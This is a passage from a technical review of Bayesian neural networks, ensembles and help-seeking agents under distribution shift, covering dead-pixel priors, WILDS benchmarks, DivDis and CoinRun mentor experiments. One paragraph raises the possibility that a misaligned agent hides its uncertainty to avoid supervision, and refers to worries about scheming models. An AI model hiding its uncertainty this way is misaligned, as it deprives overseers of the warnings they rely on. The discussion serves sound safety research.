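In the MAP network they add nothing. The Bayesian learner differs because it samples weights from the prior instead of taking only the prior's peak. Zero is the most probable value for each weight, but a network in which all 100 weights are close to zero is extremely improbable.

Random errors with an average of zero can cancel out when one averages many networks, as they do in linear regression. If the prediction is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and *x*₂ was always 0 in training, the average of *w*₂ over the posterior is 0, so the average prediction is the same as the MAP prediction whatever value *x*₂ takes later. A linear Bayesian learner thus does what advocates hope for, since its best guess stays sensible while the spread around it grows.

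Neural networks pass each sum through a nonlinear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with 0. For example, a neuron might receive an input of 1 from the rest of the image, while the dead pixels add 3 in one sampled network and −3 in another.

| Type of neuron | Output with +3 | Output with −3 | Average of the two | MAP output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
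| Negative values become 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The nonlinear function keeps the positive error but cuts off most of the negative one, so the average is double what it should be. This happens in every neuron of the first layer, differently in each sampled network, and later layers receive the distorted values. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that if the stray pixel is bright enough and the other weights are bounded, the class that a typical sampled network predicts no longer depends on the rest of the image. Averaging such networks can therefore recover little information about the image. In the earlier study, individual HMC networks classified about 20% of digits correctly at a noise level where an ordinary network still classified nearly 60% correctly.

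Any fixed linear relation among the inputs has the same effect as dead pixels, though it may be harder to spot. If two neighbouring pixels always have equal values in training, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. When a shift makes the pixels unequal, this random difference affects the network's output. Convolutional networks apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, so the relation must hold within patches to have this effect.

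This explanation partly predicts which corruptions do the most damage. Noise breaks such relations, while shifting the whole digit sideways mostly preserves them. On CIFAR-10, Bayesian networks were especially vulnerable to noise, and on digits they were most competitive when the images were shifted, rotated or rescaled. But the most striking failures on digits came from fog and changes of brightness, where one Bayesian network did no better than random guessing. Both corruptions change the average pixel value, which distorts the output of any convolutional filter whose weights don't sum to zero. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested the explanation directly by adding noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This hardly affected the ordinary network, but the Bayesian one lost much of its accuracy. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest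 variation, the two networks did about equally well.

This also explains why the methods that need less computation did better. An ensemble averages MAP solutions, in which dead pixels have no effect. SWAG uses weights from late in ordinary training, after weight decay has shrunk the irrelevant ones. The usual variational method can't represent most linear relations between weights, so it can't reproduce the posterior's independent random values along those directions. Dead pixels themselves still reduce its accuracy, however. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues had already suggested that the success of Bayesian methods on corrupted images might be a sign of poor approximation.

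### Repairing the prior

The failure is consistent with Bayes' rule. The prior gives a high probability to networks that respond strongly to pixels that were never lit in the training data. The data can't correct this, so it carries over to the posterior. This clearly illustrates Greenblatt's claim that a Bayesian learner's reliability depends on its prior.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues therefore changed the prior for the first layer. They compute the covariance matrix Σ of the training inputs, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction, and use a bell curve with covariance

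αΣ + εI,

where α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. A pixel that never varies contributes nothing to Σ, so its weight has a variance of only ε and stays near zero in every sampled network. Pixels that vary a lot keep a wide prior. The labels play no part in this, so the researchers consider it a legitimate prior.

The new prior made Bayesian networks competitive with ensembles in most of the tests. For convolutional networks on MNIST, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. It helped little with fog and brightness changes, which required a second prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights near zero. Each of the two priors works for a kind of shift that researchers already understood. Other standard priors, with heavier tails than a Gaussian, didn't solve the problem.

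### A test with a shortcut

Corrupted images are a different problem from CoinRun, where two rules fitted the training data. One small experiment in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* is closer to CoinRun. The researchers altered the MNIST training images so that ten pixels revealed the correct digit. A network could learn to read either the digit or the ten pixels, but the test images didn't have those pixels.

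| Learner | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (MAP) | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Ensemble of ten | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| Bayesian, usual prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Bayesian, repaired prior | 87.0% | 64.4% |

The argument between Skalse and Greenblatt called for this kind of experiment, in which all the learners had the same ambiguous data. Skalse is right that keeping several hypotheses can help. With the convolutional network, the Bayesian average was about 16 points better than a single network. But an ensemble was another nine points better and took far less computation, about 1,000 passes through the data compared with around 500,000 for HMC.

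The repaired prior didn't help with the shortcut because the ten pixels varied greatly in training and so received a wide prior. The two kinds of distribution shift need different remedies, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. This result comes from a single artificial dataset and has no margins of error, so it can't establish much more than that.

### Accuracy and calibration on realistic data

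Most practical interest is in methods that need less computation, applied to larger networks. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared about a dozen of them on WILDS, a collection of datasets whose shifts come from real applications, such as wildlife cameras in new locations. It measured accuracy and calibration separately. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, computed over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

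Their results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images show how far the two can diverge. The HMC row uses the networks from Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues.

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, worst corruption | Calibration error, worst corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (MAP) | 92.5% | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| Ensemble | 94.4% | 73.3% | 7.5 points |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 69.6% | 1.8 points |
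| Ensemble of SWAG models | 94.0% | 72.8% | 8.2 points |
| Variational (Bayes By Backprop) | 89.8% | 58.4% | 26.8 points |
| HMC | 90.3% | 59.2% | 5.5 points |

On the worst corruption, the ordinary network was about 91% confident on average but right only 69% of the time. SWAG made nearly as many mistakes but was only about 71% confident, so it improved calibration much more than accuracy. The ordinary network and the ensemble were overconfident, while the ensemble of SWAG models was underconfident. The HMC networks made many errors but were fairly well calibrated. Their accuracy isn't strictly comparable with the rest, because the ordinary network started from a higher accuracy here than in the original HMC study, which suggests a different training procedure.

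Seligmann and colleagues also measured how closely each method's predictions matched those of HMC. On the worst corruption, an ensemble of variational models matched HMC most closely and was right 65.7% of the time. The ordinary ensemble was more accurate than all the other Bayesian approximations, although its predictions were further from HMC's than most of theirs were. Closeness to the posterior therefore doesn't explain why ensembles are accurate under corruption.

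On the WILDS datasets, ensembles generally improved accuracy on images. In wildlife photographs from new locations, an ordinary network identified 70.8% of animals correctly, an ensemble 75.2%, and an ensemble of SWAG models 76.2%. The calibration error fell from 14 points for the ordinary network to about 2 for the ensemble and 3 for the SWAG ensemble. Another task is to estimate wealth in Africa from satellite images. Its main score is the correlation between estimated and actual wealth in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower. An ordinary network scored 0.49 and an ensemble 0.52, a difference well within the margin of error. The ordinary network scored 0.67 without the shift, so the ensemble recovered at best less than a fifth of the loss.

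The results were different on two text datasets, one of online comments and one of product reviews. Ensembles were no more accurate than single models, and the most accurate methods were variational ones, which had done badly on some of the image tasks. On the reviews, however, these methods were significantly more overconfident than an ordinary network.

Many of these models matched or beat methods designed specifically for distribution shift. No single approximation was best on every dataset, and a developer couldn't have used the results on one dataset to predict the best approximation for another. In an earlier test on WILDS, *Laplace Redux* (2021) also found that the main benefit was better calibration. A low-compute Bayesian approximation applied to an already trained network was much better calibrated than the network alone, and about as well calibrated as an ensemble.

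Results from 2026 are no clearer on accuracy. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) compares nine approximate methods for identifying sleep stages, and still describes it as unsettled whether Bayesian averaging systematically improves reliability under distribution shift. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), which tests its own method on fine-tuned language models, reports that the method had the best accuracy on five of six shifted datasets.

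*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) measured coverage, meaning how often the true value falls inside a model's predicted range, on seven engineering datasets. On data like the training data, Bayesian networks and ensembles averaged about 96% coverage. Coverage fell under a mild shift and collapsed under a severe one, where no method that made a prediction for every input kept its intended coverage. A developer who checks calibration only on familiar or mildly shifted data may therefore misjudge it under a severe shift.

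### Whether ordinary training is already Bayesian

Greenblatt had suggested that a posterior with a network-like prior would behave much like an ensemble. Research on stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, gives this some support. Each step is noisy because it estimates the direction of improvement from a small random batch of examples. If the step size stays constant, the weights keep moving around near a good solution. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that with a suitable step size and other settings, the distribution of the values they take approximates the posterior.

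*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tested whether gradient descent behaves like Bayesian sampling. The researchers trained networks many times on the same data until the networks made no training errors, and estimated how often training produced each function (a particular way of labelling inputs). They then estimated the Bayesian posterior probability of the same functions. The two estimates were closely correlated, and a small number of functions, which tended to be simple, accounted for most of the probability in both. The researchers conclude that gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian sampler to a first approximation, so a network's preference for simple functions comes mainly from its architecture and not from the training method.

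If one training run is roughly one draw from the posterior, five runs are roughly five draws, and explicit Bayesian inference with the same prior can add little except more draws. This seems to conflict with the dead-pixel result, where ordinary training and the posterior behave very differently.

The noise in gradient descent explains the apparent conflict. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) says that gradient descent would sample from a posterior-like distribution if its noise were constant and equally strong in every direction. A weight attached to a dead pixel gets no noise, because its data gradient is always multiplied by 0. Only weight decay acts on it. If each step shrinks the weight by 0.1%, less than 1% of its initial size remains after 5,000 steps. Without weight decay, it would keep its starting value, which is usually small. Two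 networks can also label every ordinary digit identically, and so count as the same function in an experiment on ordinary digits, but respond differently when a dead pixel lights up.

Ordinary training approximates the posterior where the data constrain the network and departs from it where they don't. The unconstrained part can affect predictions on unfamiliar inputs. With the usual prior, explicit Bayesian inference adds random variation to that part, which has mostly reduced accuracy. The accuracy results don't show whether the extra variation gives better warning of unreliable predictions.

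### Training for the worst case

An infra-Bayesian agent would respond to an unknown shift by planning for a set of distributions. The nearest common practice in machine learning is worst-group training, a form of distributionally robust optimisation. The developer divides the training data into groups and minimises the average loss on the group where it is highest, instead of the average loss over all examples.

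This is a maximin rule over a credal set. Let L₁, …, L_k be the average losses of the groups, and suppose that the situations in use will be a mixture of the groups with unknown shares q₁, …, q_k. Then

max over q of (q₁L₁ + … + q_kL_k) = max(L₁, …, L_k),

because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. Guarding against the worst group thus guards against every possible mixture.

Suppose 95% of the birds in a set of photographs are in nature and 5% are in streets. A rule that relies on the background misclassifies all the street birds and no others, so its error rate is 5% overall and 100% in its worst group. A rule that relies on the bird's shape misclassifies 8% of the birds in each group. Ordinary training selects the background rule because its overall error is lower (5% against 8%), while worst-group training selects the shape rule because its worst-group error is lower (8%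 against 100%).

If there are no street birds in the training data, that group has no loss to measure and the method can't distinguish between the rules. The adversary that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used against goal misgeneralisation needed distinguishing levels for the same reason. A large network may also fit every training photograph perfectly, which gives every group a loss of 0. The objective then no longer favours either rule unless developers limit the fitting.

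Someone has to define the groups, just as an infra-Bayesian designer has to choose a credal set's boundaries. Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, propose inferring the credal set from data. Ordinary learning theory assumes one training set from one unknown distribution, but they start from several training sets, each possibly from a different distribution, and construct a credal set that describes how the distributions vary. They prove bounds on a model's expected loss in deployment, both with and without the assumption that the right model is among the candidates.

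Suppose three hospitals supply X-rays, and 10%, 20% and 30% of their patients have pneumonia. A classifier misses 20% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy, so its error rate is 0.05 + 0.15*p*, where *p* is the share of patients who are sick. If the credal set includes every share from 10% to 30%, the worst-case error rate is 9.5%. A fourth hospital with 50% sick patients would have an error rate of 12.5%, outside the bound. Adding more hospitals would probably widen the set, which makes this a more principled way to choose its limits than guessing, but the bound still relies on new situations resembling the variation developers have already seen.

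Planning for the worst mixture is also only one idea of what good generalisation means. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (2024) points out that the field lacks a precise definition and that each existing method assumes a particular one. The paper proposes a learner that avoids committing too early to one definition, such as average or worst-case performance. This addresses uncertainty about the objective, but it doesn't supply the examples needed to distinguish two rules that agree on all the data.

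### Wider training data as the rival remedy

The most obvious rival to all these methods is to train on more varied data, and in particular to start from a network that has already learned from a very large and varied collection, which is called pretraining. The dead-pixel example shows why this should work. In linear regression, if a pixel has brightness *x* in *n* training images, the variance of its weight falls from α² to

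1 / (1/α² + *n* × *x*²/σ²),

where α is the prior's standard deviation and σ is that of the noise in the labels. With α = 0.1, σ = 1 and *x* = 1, 900 images with the pixel lit reduce the weight's standard deviation from 0.1 to about 0.03, and 9,900 reduce it to 0.01. A Bayesian network would no longer have a random response to that pixel.

Training on very little data has a similar effect. With 50 training digits, the HMC networks of Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues scored 53.4% and ordinary ones 66.4%. With 1,000, both scored about 90%. The researchers attribute the gap to the fact that a small sample will, by chance, leave many directions unconstrained.

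More varied data can also remove a shortcut altogether. In the test with ten telltale pixels, the ordinary fully connected network scored 88.7%, and Bayesian averaging raised this by about two points. The same kind of network scores 98.5% when its training images contain no such pixels. This is the most that better data could achieve, because removing the pixels removes the ambiguity completely. In CoinRun, however, moving the coin in even a small share of levels made a large difference. On present evidence, a developer who can obtain examples that distinguish the rules should expect them to improve accuracy more than a better approximation to the posterior would.

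This advice doesn't help with shifts that nobody anticipates. Pretraining is attractive partly because it doesn't require anyone to anticipate each shift, but even a very large dataset can contain the same misleading pattern throughout, in which case its size doesn't help.

Pretraining and Bayesian methods are compatible in principle. Most of the WILDS results come from fine-tuned pretrained networks, and in many of them Bayesian methods improved on ordinary fine-tuning. Seligmann and colleagues didn't vary the pretraining data, so we can't tell from their study whether pretraining or Bayesian methods contribute more.

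Pretraining may also make ensembles less useful. The researchers suspect that ensembles failed on the text datasets because every member started from the same pretrained network and ended up in the same region of the posterior. Image ensembles still helped when their members shared a starting point, so the problem may be specific to the text model or the tasks. If the researchers' explanation is right, a varied ensemble of language models would need several separately pretrained networks, and pretraining is usually by far the most expensive part of building a language model.

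## Neural network experiments: disagreement as a warning

Bayesian networks with the usual prior did badly on noisy images because each sampled network responded differently, and at random, to pixels that were dark throughout training. But when the sampled networks disagree about an image, a system can treat its prediction as unreliable and leave the decision to someone else.

### From disagreement to an alarm

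A developer who wants such an alarm needs a measure of disagreement and a threshold. A simple way to choose the threshold is to compute the measure on held-out familiar data and take the value that only 5% of inputs exceed. The system then abstains or asks for help whenever the disagreement on a new input exceeds the threshold. About 5% of familiar inputs will trigger a false alarm, and the alarm is useful if a much larger share of the system's errors on unfamiliar inputs trigger it.

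Low confidence alone is a poor measure of whether an input is unfamiliar, because it can have two causes. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. For example, a smudged digit may look equally like a 1 and a 7, and further training would not settle which it is. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more data of the right kind would reduce. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, warn that a measure which combines the two can make a familiar but ambiguous input look unfamiliar.

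The usual way to separate them uses entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) × log₂ p(y).

A certain prediction has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even choice between two answers has 1 bit. If n networks make predictions p₁, …, pₙ with average p̄, then

H(p̄) = (1/n) × Σ H(pᵢ) + disagreement.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, which estimates the noise. The disagreement term, called mutual information, is zero when all the networks make the same prediction and grows as their predictions diverge.

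| Probability that the digit is a 7 | Total (bits) | Noise (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every network gives 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half give 0.9, half give 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Half give 1, half give 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Every network gives 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The total is the same in the first three rows, but only the disagreement shows that the networks have learned different rules. In the last row, every network is almost certain that the digit isn't a 7. If it is a 7, they are all wrong and the formula gives no warning, because it detects missing knowledge only when the networks disagree.

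### When every network learns the shortcut

Suppose that each network in an ensemble independently learns the shortcut with probability 0.95 and the intended rule otherwise. With five networks, there is a 77% chance (0.95^5) that all of them learn the shortcut, leaving no disagreement to warn the developer. With fifty networks, the chance falls to 8%. But if each network learns the shortcut with probability 0.999, the chance that all fifty do is still 95%, and a developer would need about 3,000 networks to have a 95% chance of including one with the intended rule.

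These chances apply to a whole ensemble, not to each input separately, so an ensemble that has missed the intended rule gives no warning in any new situation.

A larger ensemble is also more likely to disagree for trivial reasons. Suppose each network makes an isolated error on 1% of familiar inputs, independently of the others. The table shows how often an alarm sounds when the shortcut has probability 0.95, ignoring isolated errors in the new situation.

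| Ensemble | Networks that must dissent | Ensembles that detect the shift | False alarms on familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 networks | 1 | 23% | 5% |
| 50 networks | 1 | 92% | 39% |
| 50 networks | 2 | 72% | 9% |
| 50 networks | 3 | 46% | 1% |

When the intended rule has a weight of 0.05, fifty networks with a threshold of three detect the shift twice as often as five networks do, with far fewer false alarms, so the extra samples are worthwhile. With a weight of 0.001, the same threshold would detect the shift in only about one ensemble in 50,000.

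An exact posterior has much the same problem. If the intended rule has a weight of 0.001 and every hypothesis predicts its answer with certainty, the disagreement is about 0.01 bits. A familiar input on which hypotheses with 1% of the posterior weight give a different answer produces 0.08 bits, so a threshold low enough to detect the shortcut would also flag trivial disagreements.

### Why unfamiliar inputs may cause no disagreement

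D'Angelo and Henning show that Bayesian networks aren't guaranteed to detect unfamiliar inputs well. Researchers often assume that they do, because the data determine the networks' predictions only near the training examples. D'Angelo and Henning's simplest counterexample has only two hypotheses, which make different predictions for every input. Enough training data will rule one of them out, and the learner is then certain about every input, including those unlike anything in the training data.

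What matters is the prior over functions, meaning how plausible the learner considers each possible relation between inputs and outputs before seeing any data. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian learner whose prior applies directly to functions and whose posterior a computer can calculate exactly. One popular prior for it makes the function's values at two inputs a distance d apart correlated by exp(−d²/2l²), where l sets how quickly the correlation fades. After a single noise-free observation, the remaining uncertainty at distance d, as a fraction of the original standard deviation, is

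√(1 − exp(−d²/l²)).

The learner's uncertainty is 0 at the observed input, 0.80 at a distance of l and 0.99 at 2l. Because it rises with distance from the data, it is a good detector of out-of-distribution inputs.

If the prior instead allows only straight lines through the origin, one noise-free observation away from the origin fixes the slope, and the learner has no uncertainty left at any distance from that observation. Both posteriors are exact, but only the first can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

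A Bayesian network with infinitely wide layers is equivalent to a Gaussian process under suitable priors, so D'Angelo and Henning could study it without approximating the posterior. With ReLU units, the common type that replaces negative values with 0, the uncertainty didn't follow the distribution of the training data well. Cosine units came much closer to the good detector above. Using HMC on networks of ordinary width gave similar results. The prior for the weights also mattered, since two priors that fitted the same data gave vastly different uncertainty away from it.

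They also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits and then showed it pictures of clothing. One ordinary digit produced much more uncertainty than one of the clothing pictures, so no uncertainty threshold could separate the two groups perfectly. The researchers chose these two images as extreme cases, so this comparison can't be used to estimate how often the detector fails.

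A prior that improves predictions can also make a model less likely to warn that an input is unlike its training data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted two Gaussian processes to data with a repeating pattern. The one whose prior assumed repetition had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029, though the margins of error overlap), but its uncertainty stayed low far outside the training range. That low uncertainty is justified if the pattern continues there, but if the pattern stops, the model makes errors without warning.

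The repaired prior for dead pixels involves the same trade-off. The sampled networks respond randomly to noise in those pixels, which lowers accuracy but makes the networks disagree. The repair removes most of these responses, and with them the disagreement that would have revealed the noise.

D'Angelo and Henning add that, in earlier tests, Bayesian networks were often only marginally better than non-Bayesian models at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They also object that the usual tests, which use a few chosen unfamiliar datasets, cover very little of the range of inputs a system might encounter. They suggest generating inputs about which the network is confident and checking whether these resemble the training data.

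Disagreement may be a weaker warning in larger networks. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) averages networks in groups and then compares the groups. If individual outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages of groups of 25 have a standard deviation of only 0.04, because the differences within each group mostly cancel out. In the experiments, disagreement between groups fell as the groups grew, and so did the chance that an unfamiliar input scored higher than a familiar one. Wide single networks showed a similar pattern, possibly because each already acts like an average of many smaller ones, though the paper allows for other explanations.

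This is relevant to Greenblatt's suggestion that an ordinary network may be an implicit ensemble of a vast number of models. If he is right, the variety inside each network could make separately trained networks agree more, and we would then learn less by comparing them.

### Training hypotheses to disagree

If the intended rule has little weight, a developer can search for it deliberately instead of waiting for it to appear in a random sample. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) does this with a method called DivDis. In its example, many patients whose chest X-rays show a collapsed lung already have a drain fitted to treat it. A classifier can learn to recognise the drain, and then it does worse on the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

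DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. It needs labelled training data and unlabelled examples from the new situation. Training rewards every head for correct answers on the labelled data, and penalises pairs of heads whose predictions on the unlabelled data depend on each other.

For example, suppose all the cows in the labelled photographs stand on grass and all the camels on sand, while the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of all four combinations. If both heads use the background, one head's answer reveals the other's, and the penalty is high. If one head uses the animal and the other uses the background, they agree on half the unlabelled photographs, and one head's answer gives no information about the other's, so the penalty is zero. Rewarding disagreement alone could have produced a second head that used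 the same background but reversed the first head's answers on the unlabelled photographs.

The developer then has to choose a head. DivDis finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most, and a person labels them. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, though in one experiment a single label was enough.

The method was tested on photographs of birds. In the training data, every water bird appears over water and every land bird over land. The score is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background has the lowest accuracy.

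| Method, with two networks or heads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, choosing the better member with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The middle row shows that the ordinary ensemble failed because neither network had learned to rely on the bird. Letting a person choose the better network raised the score by only about one point. With four labels from the new situation, DivDis also did better than two methods that retrained a network on 128 such labels.

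DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on tumour images from a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled data. But it wasn't always the best method. On photographs of faces where the shortcut was only partly reliable in training, it reached 55.0% accuracy in the worst group. A competing method reached 81.1% when the researchers could tune it using group labels, and 40.6% when they couldn't.

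The main assumption is that developers have unlabelled examples from the new situation, and that the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers on some of them. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tests how much the mix of these examples matters by varying the share of them on which the shortcut gives the right answer. It compares DivDis with a related method, D-BAT, which trains a second network to contradict the first on every unlabelled example.

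| Share on which the shortcut is right | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Works best, because contradicting the shortcut gives the right answer | Does worse, because the right answers depend completely on the shortcut's |
| 50% | Does worse, because contradicting the shortcut is wrong half the time | Works best, because the two rules are independent |
| Close to 100% | Falls to chance | Falls to chance |

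Accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points when the mix differed from the one that suited the method best. A developer without labels for the new data doesn't know the mix, and so doesn't know which method to use. Switching from the best architecture and pretraining to the second best also lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Training more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement. Benoit and colleagues assumed that someone always picks the best hypothesis afterwards, so a developer could do worse than these results suggest.

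Deliberate diversity is therefore a promising way to fix a shortcut that developers suspect and can collect examples of, but it is much less useful for warning of shifts that nobody foresaw. Armstrong and colleagues' agent had a similar advantage in CoinRun because it explored altered levels before it had to perform in them.

### Agents that ask a mentor

An agent must decide at every step whether to act or ask for help, and its earlier actions affect whether help can still make a difference. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tests this in CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin at the right-hand end ignore it when it is elsewhere. Trinh and colleagues trained a second agent, the mentor, on levels where the coin had been moved. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action. They tested each method on 1,000 of these altered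 levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise.

The researchers first tried five measures of confidence, all computed from the agent's preferences among its possible actions. They set the thresholds using ordinary levels, so a threshold at the 20th percentile makes the agent ask on 20% of steps in those levels. The agent asked on nearly the same share of steps in the altered levels, so overall its confidence gave almost no sign of the change.

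Asking for help based on any of the five measures still led to more reward than no help. But the agent mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the far wall. A much simpler rule, asking at random with a fixed probability at every step, earned significantly more reward for the same amount of help. This is probably because random requests come throughout the level, including before the agent has missed the coin.

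Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD, which learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of unfamiliarity. It did better than the confidence measures, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the screen, but it only matched asking at random.

To see how much better an agent could do, they used the altered levels themselves to train two rules for when to ask the mentor. Agents using either rule earned far more reward than agents that asked at random, and more than the mentor earned alone.

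| What the trained rule sees | Asks when the coin is visible | Asks when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | 11.4% of steps | 0% |
| The agent's internal representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The rule that took the screen as input had learned to ask for help when the coin appeared. The other asked near ledges, wherever the coin was, and did well partly because many coins lay on ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation probably doesn't include the coin. The evidence isn't conclusive, since ledges may just have been easier to learn to use. If the conclusion is right, though, sampling more similar networks won't help, because networks that don't represent the coin can't disagree about it.

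In 2026, Pavel Czempin and colleagues followed this up with a version in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level, and they included an ensemble. Plaut, a co-author, reports in his research agenda that neither the ensemble nor Deep SVDD did better than a random baseline that used the same amount of help. The baseline decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over control. If the agent alone scored 8 on average and the mentor 10, for example, handing over in half the levels would score 9, so a detector that used the mentor equally often would need to score more than 9 to contribute anything.

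The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked for help when the probability of its preferred action was low. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer it went without finishing a level, the more likely it was to have asked. Plaut warns that the second method works only because going to the wrong end of a level is harmless. He would like to see a test in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent, so that asking afterwards would be useless.

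The ensemble result is the most direct evidence on Skalse's hope that keeping several hypotheses would reveal misgeneralisation, and it is negative. However, it comes from one game and doesn't distinguish between networks that all learned to go right and networks that never represented the coin. The experiments didn't include a deliberately diversified ensemble, which might have separated these two explanations.

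A broader benchmark suggests that CoinRun isn't a special case. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to ask for help across 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The methods included confidence measures and Deep SVDD. The benchmark's version of CoinRun changes in difficulty between training and testing, so it tests whether an agent notices that it lacks the skill for a level.

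The score subtracts a penalty for every step the expert controls. The researchers varied this penalty from a sixth of the average reward per step to the full average, at which an agent that always asked for help would score about zero, and combined the results into one number. Agents had no access to the expert or the new situations during training. To choose thresholds without them, the researchers had a deliberately undertrained agent ask the normal agent for help on the training tasks.

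No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. The confidence measures did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments. When Danesh and colleagues trained a rule for when to ask on the new situations, scores improved substantially in ten environments, so the existing methods were far from the best possible. In 15 environments, rules given the raw observations did better than those given only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. This fits Trinh and colleagues' suspicion that an agent trained only to do its task doesn't retain the information needed to decide when to ask.

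### Plaut's case for caution, and what he can prove

Plaut's research agenda starts from the view that distribution shift is inevitable. Developers can't train a system on every situation, partly because the world keeps changing, and some situations are ambiguous no matter what the system has learned. There won't be enough people to watch every action, and they may be too slow. He therefore wants agents that recognise unfamiliar situations, ask for supervision themselves, and do something safe until help arrives.

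One objection is that a misaligned agent would hide its uncertainty to avoid supervision, and Plaut agrees that it probably would. He intends his approach as part of training an agent that is uncertain about its true objective and so has a reason to ask, not as a way to catch a misaligned agent after release. The approach has to work before the agent acquires a goal it would hide, so it doesn't resolve Greenblatt's worry about scheming models.

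Plaut and his collaborators have also proved that an agent can learn this way even when some mistakes are irreparable. An agent that learns only by trying can't learn reliably in such cases, as in the earlier example with two levers. In their solution, a mentor demonstrates the right action whenever the agent asks.

Plaut's agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm but asks when its current situation is too far from those it has experienced, according to a distance measure. Cohen's imitator instead asks when its leading hypotheses disagree. Plaut's key assumption, which he calls local generalisation, is that knowledge from one situation transfers to similar ones and becomes less reliable as the distance grows.

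A simplified version shows why this can limit the number of questions. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent asks whenever it is more than 0.1 away from every situation where the mentor has already helped. It can ask at most ten times, because no more than ten points that far apart fit in that range. If each situation consists of ten such numbers, and distance is the largest difference between corresponding numbers, the limit rises to ten billion.

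The full theorem covers environments that never reset. As the run gets longer, the rate at which the agent asks and its average loss compared with the mentor both approach zero. Plaut lists important limitations: the agent must compute the distances perfectly, the learning task must satisfy standard complexity conditions, and a mentor must be available.

He and Sarah Liaw removed the mentor in 2026, using stronger assumptions. Their agent has a policy from training, and at each step it either follows that policy or abstains. Abstaining earns 0 and gives the agent no information about what would have happened. Following the policy earns a positive reward in perfectly familiar situations. In unfamiliar ones the reward could be extremely negative, but it can't fall suddenly because the theorem limits how fast rewards change with distance.

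Suppose the reward is 1 in a perfectly familiar situation and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance. The policy is then certainly safe up to a distance of 0.5. At 0.6 the worst possible reward is −0.2, a small loss that the agent risks to find out whether the policy still works there. At a distance of 100 the reward could be −199, so the agent abstains. The agent explores outwards from what it knows and stops following the policy wherever it has evidence that the policy does badly. Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average loss compared with the best possible choices falls to zero over long runs, provided that each situation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution.

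Both theorems need a measure of distance that reflects what matters for the task. Plaut gives the example of a medical scan in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot is larger than 3 mm. Scans with spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm look nearly identical, but a useful measure would have to treat them as far apart. The same problem arises in CoinRun, where moving the coin changes only a few pixels but can reverse the right direction to go. Plaut argues that the agent needs only some way to recognise unfamiliar situations, not an explicit formula for distance. He considers it a key open question whether existing detectors effectively compute a suitable distance. The detectors' results in CoinRun suggest that they don't for this kind of shift.

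## Language models: reward ensembles, Bayesian fine-tuning and agents in use

In CoinRun, researchers caused the distribution shift by moving the coin, but when developers train a language model to write responses people like, the training itself causes a shift.

People first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a reward model, a network that scores single responses, so that the difference between two scores predicts which response a person would prefer:

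P(person prefers response 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₂ − r₁))).

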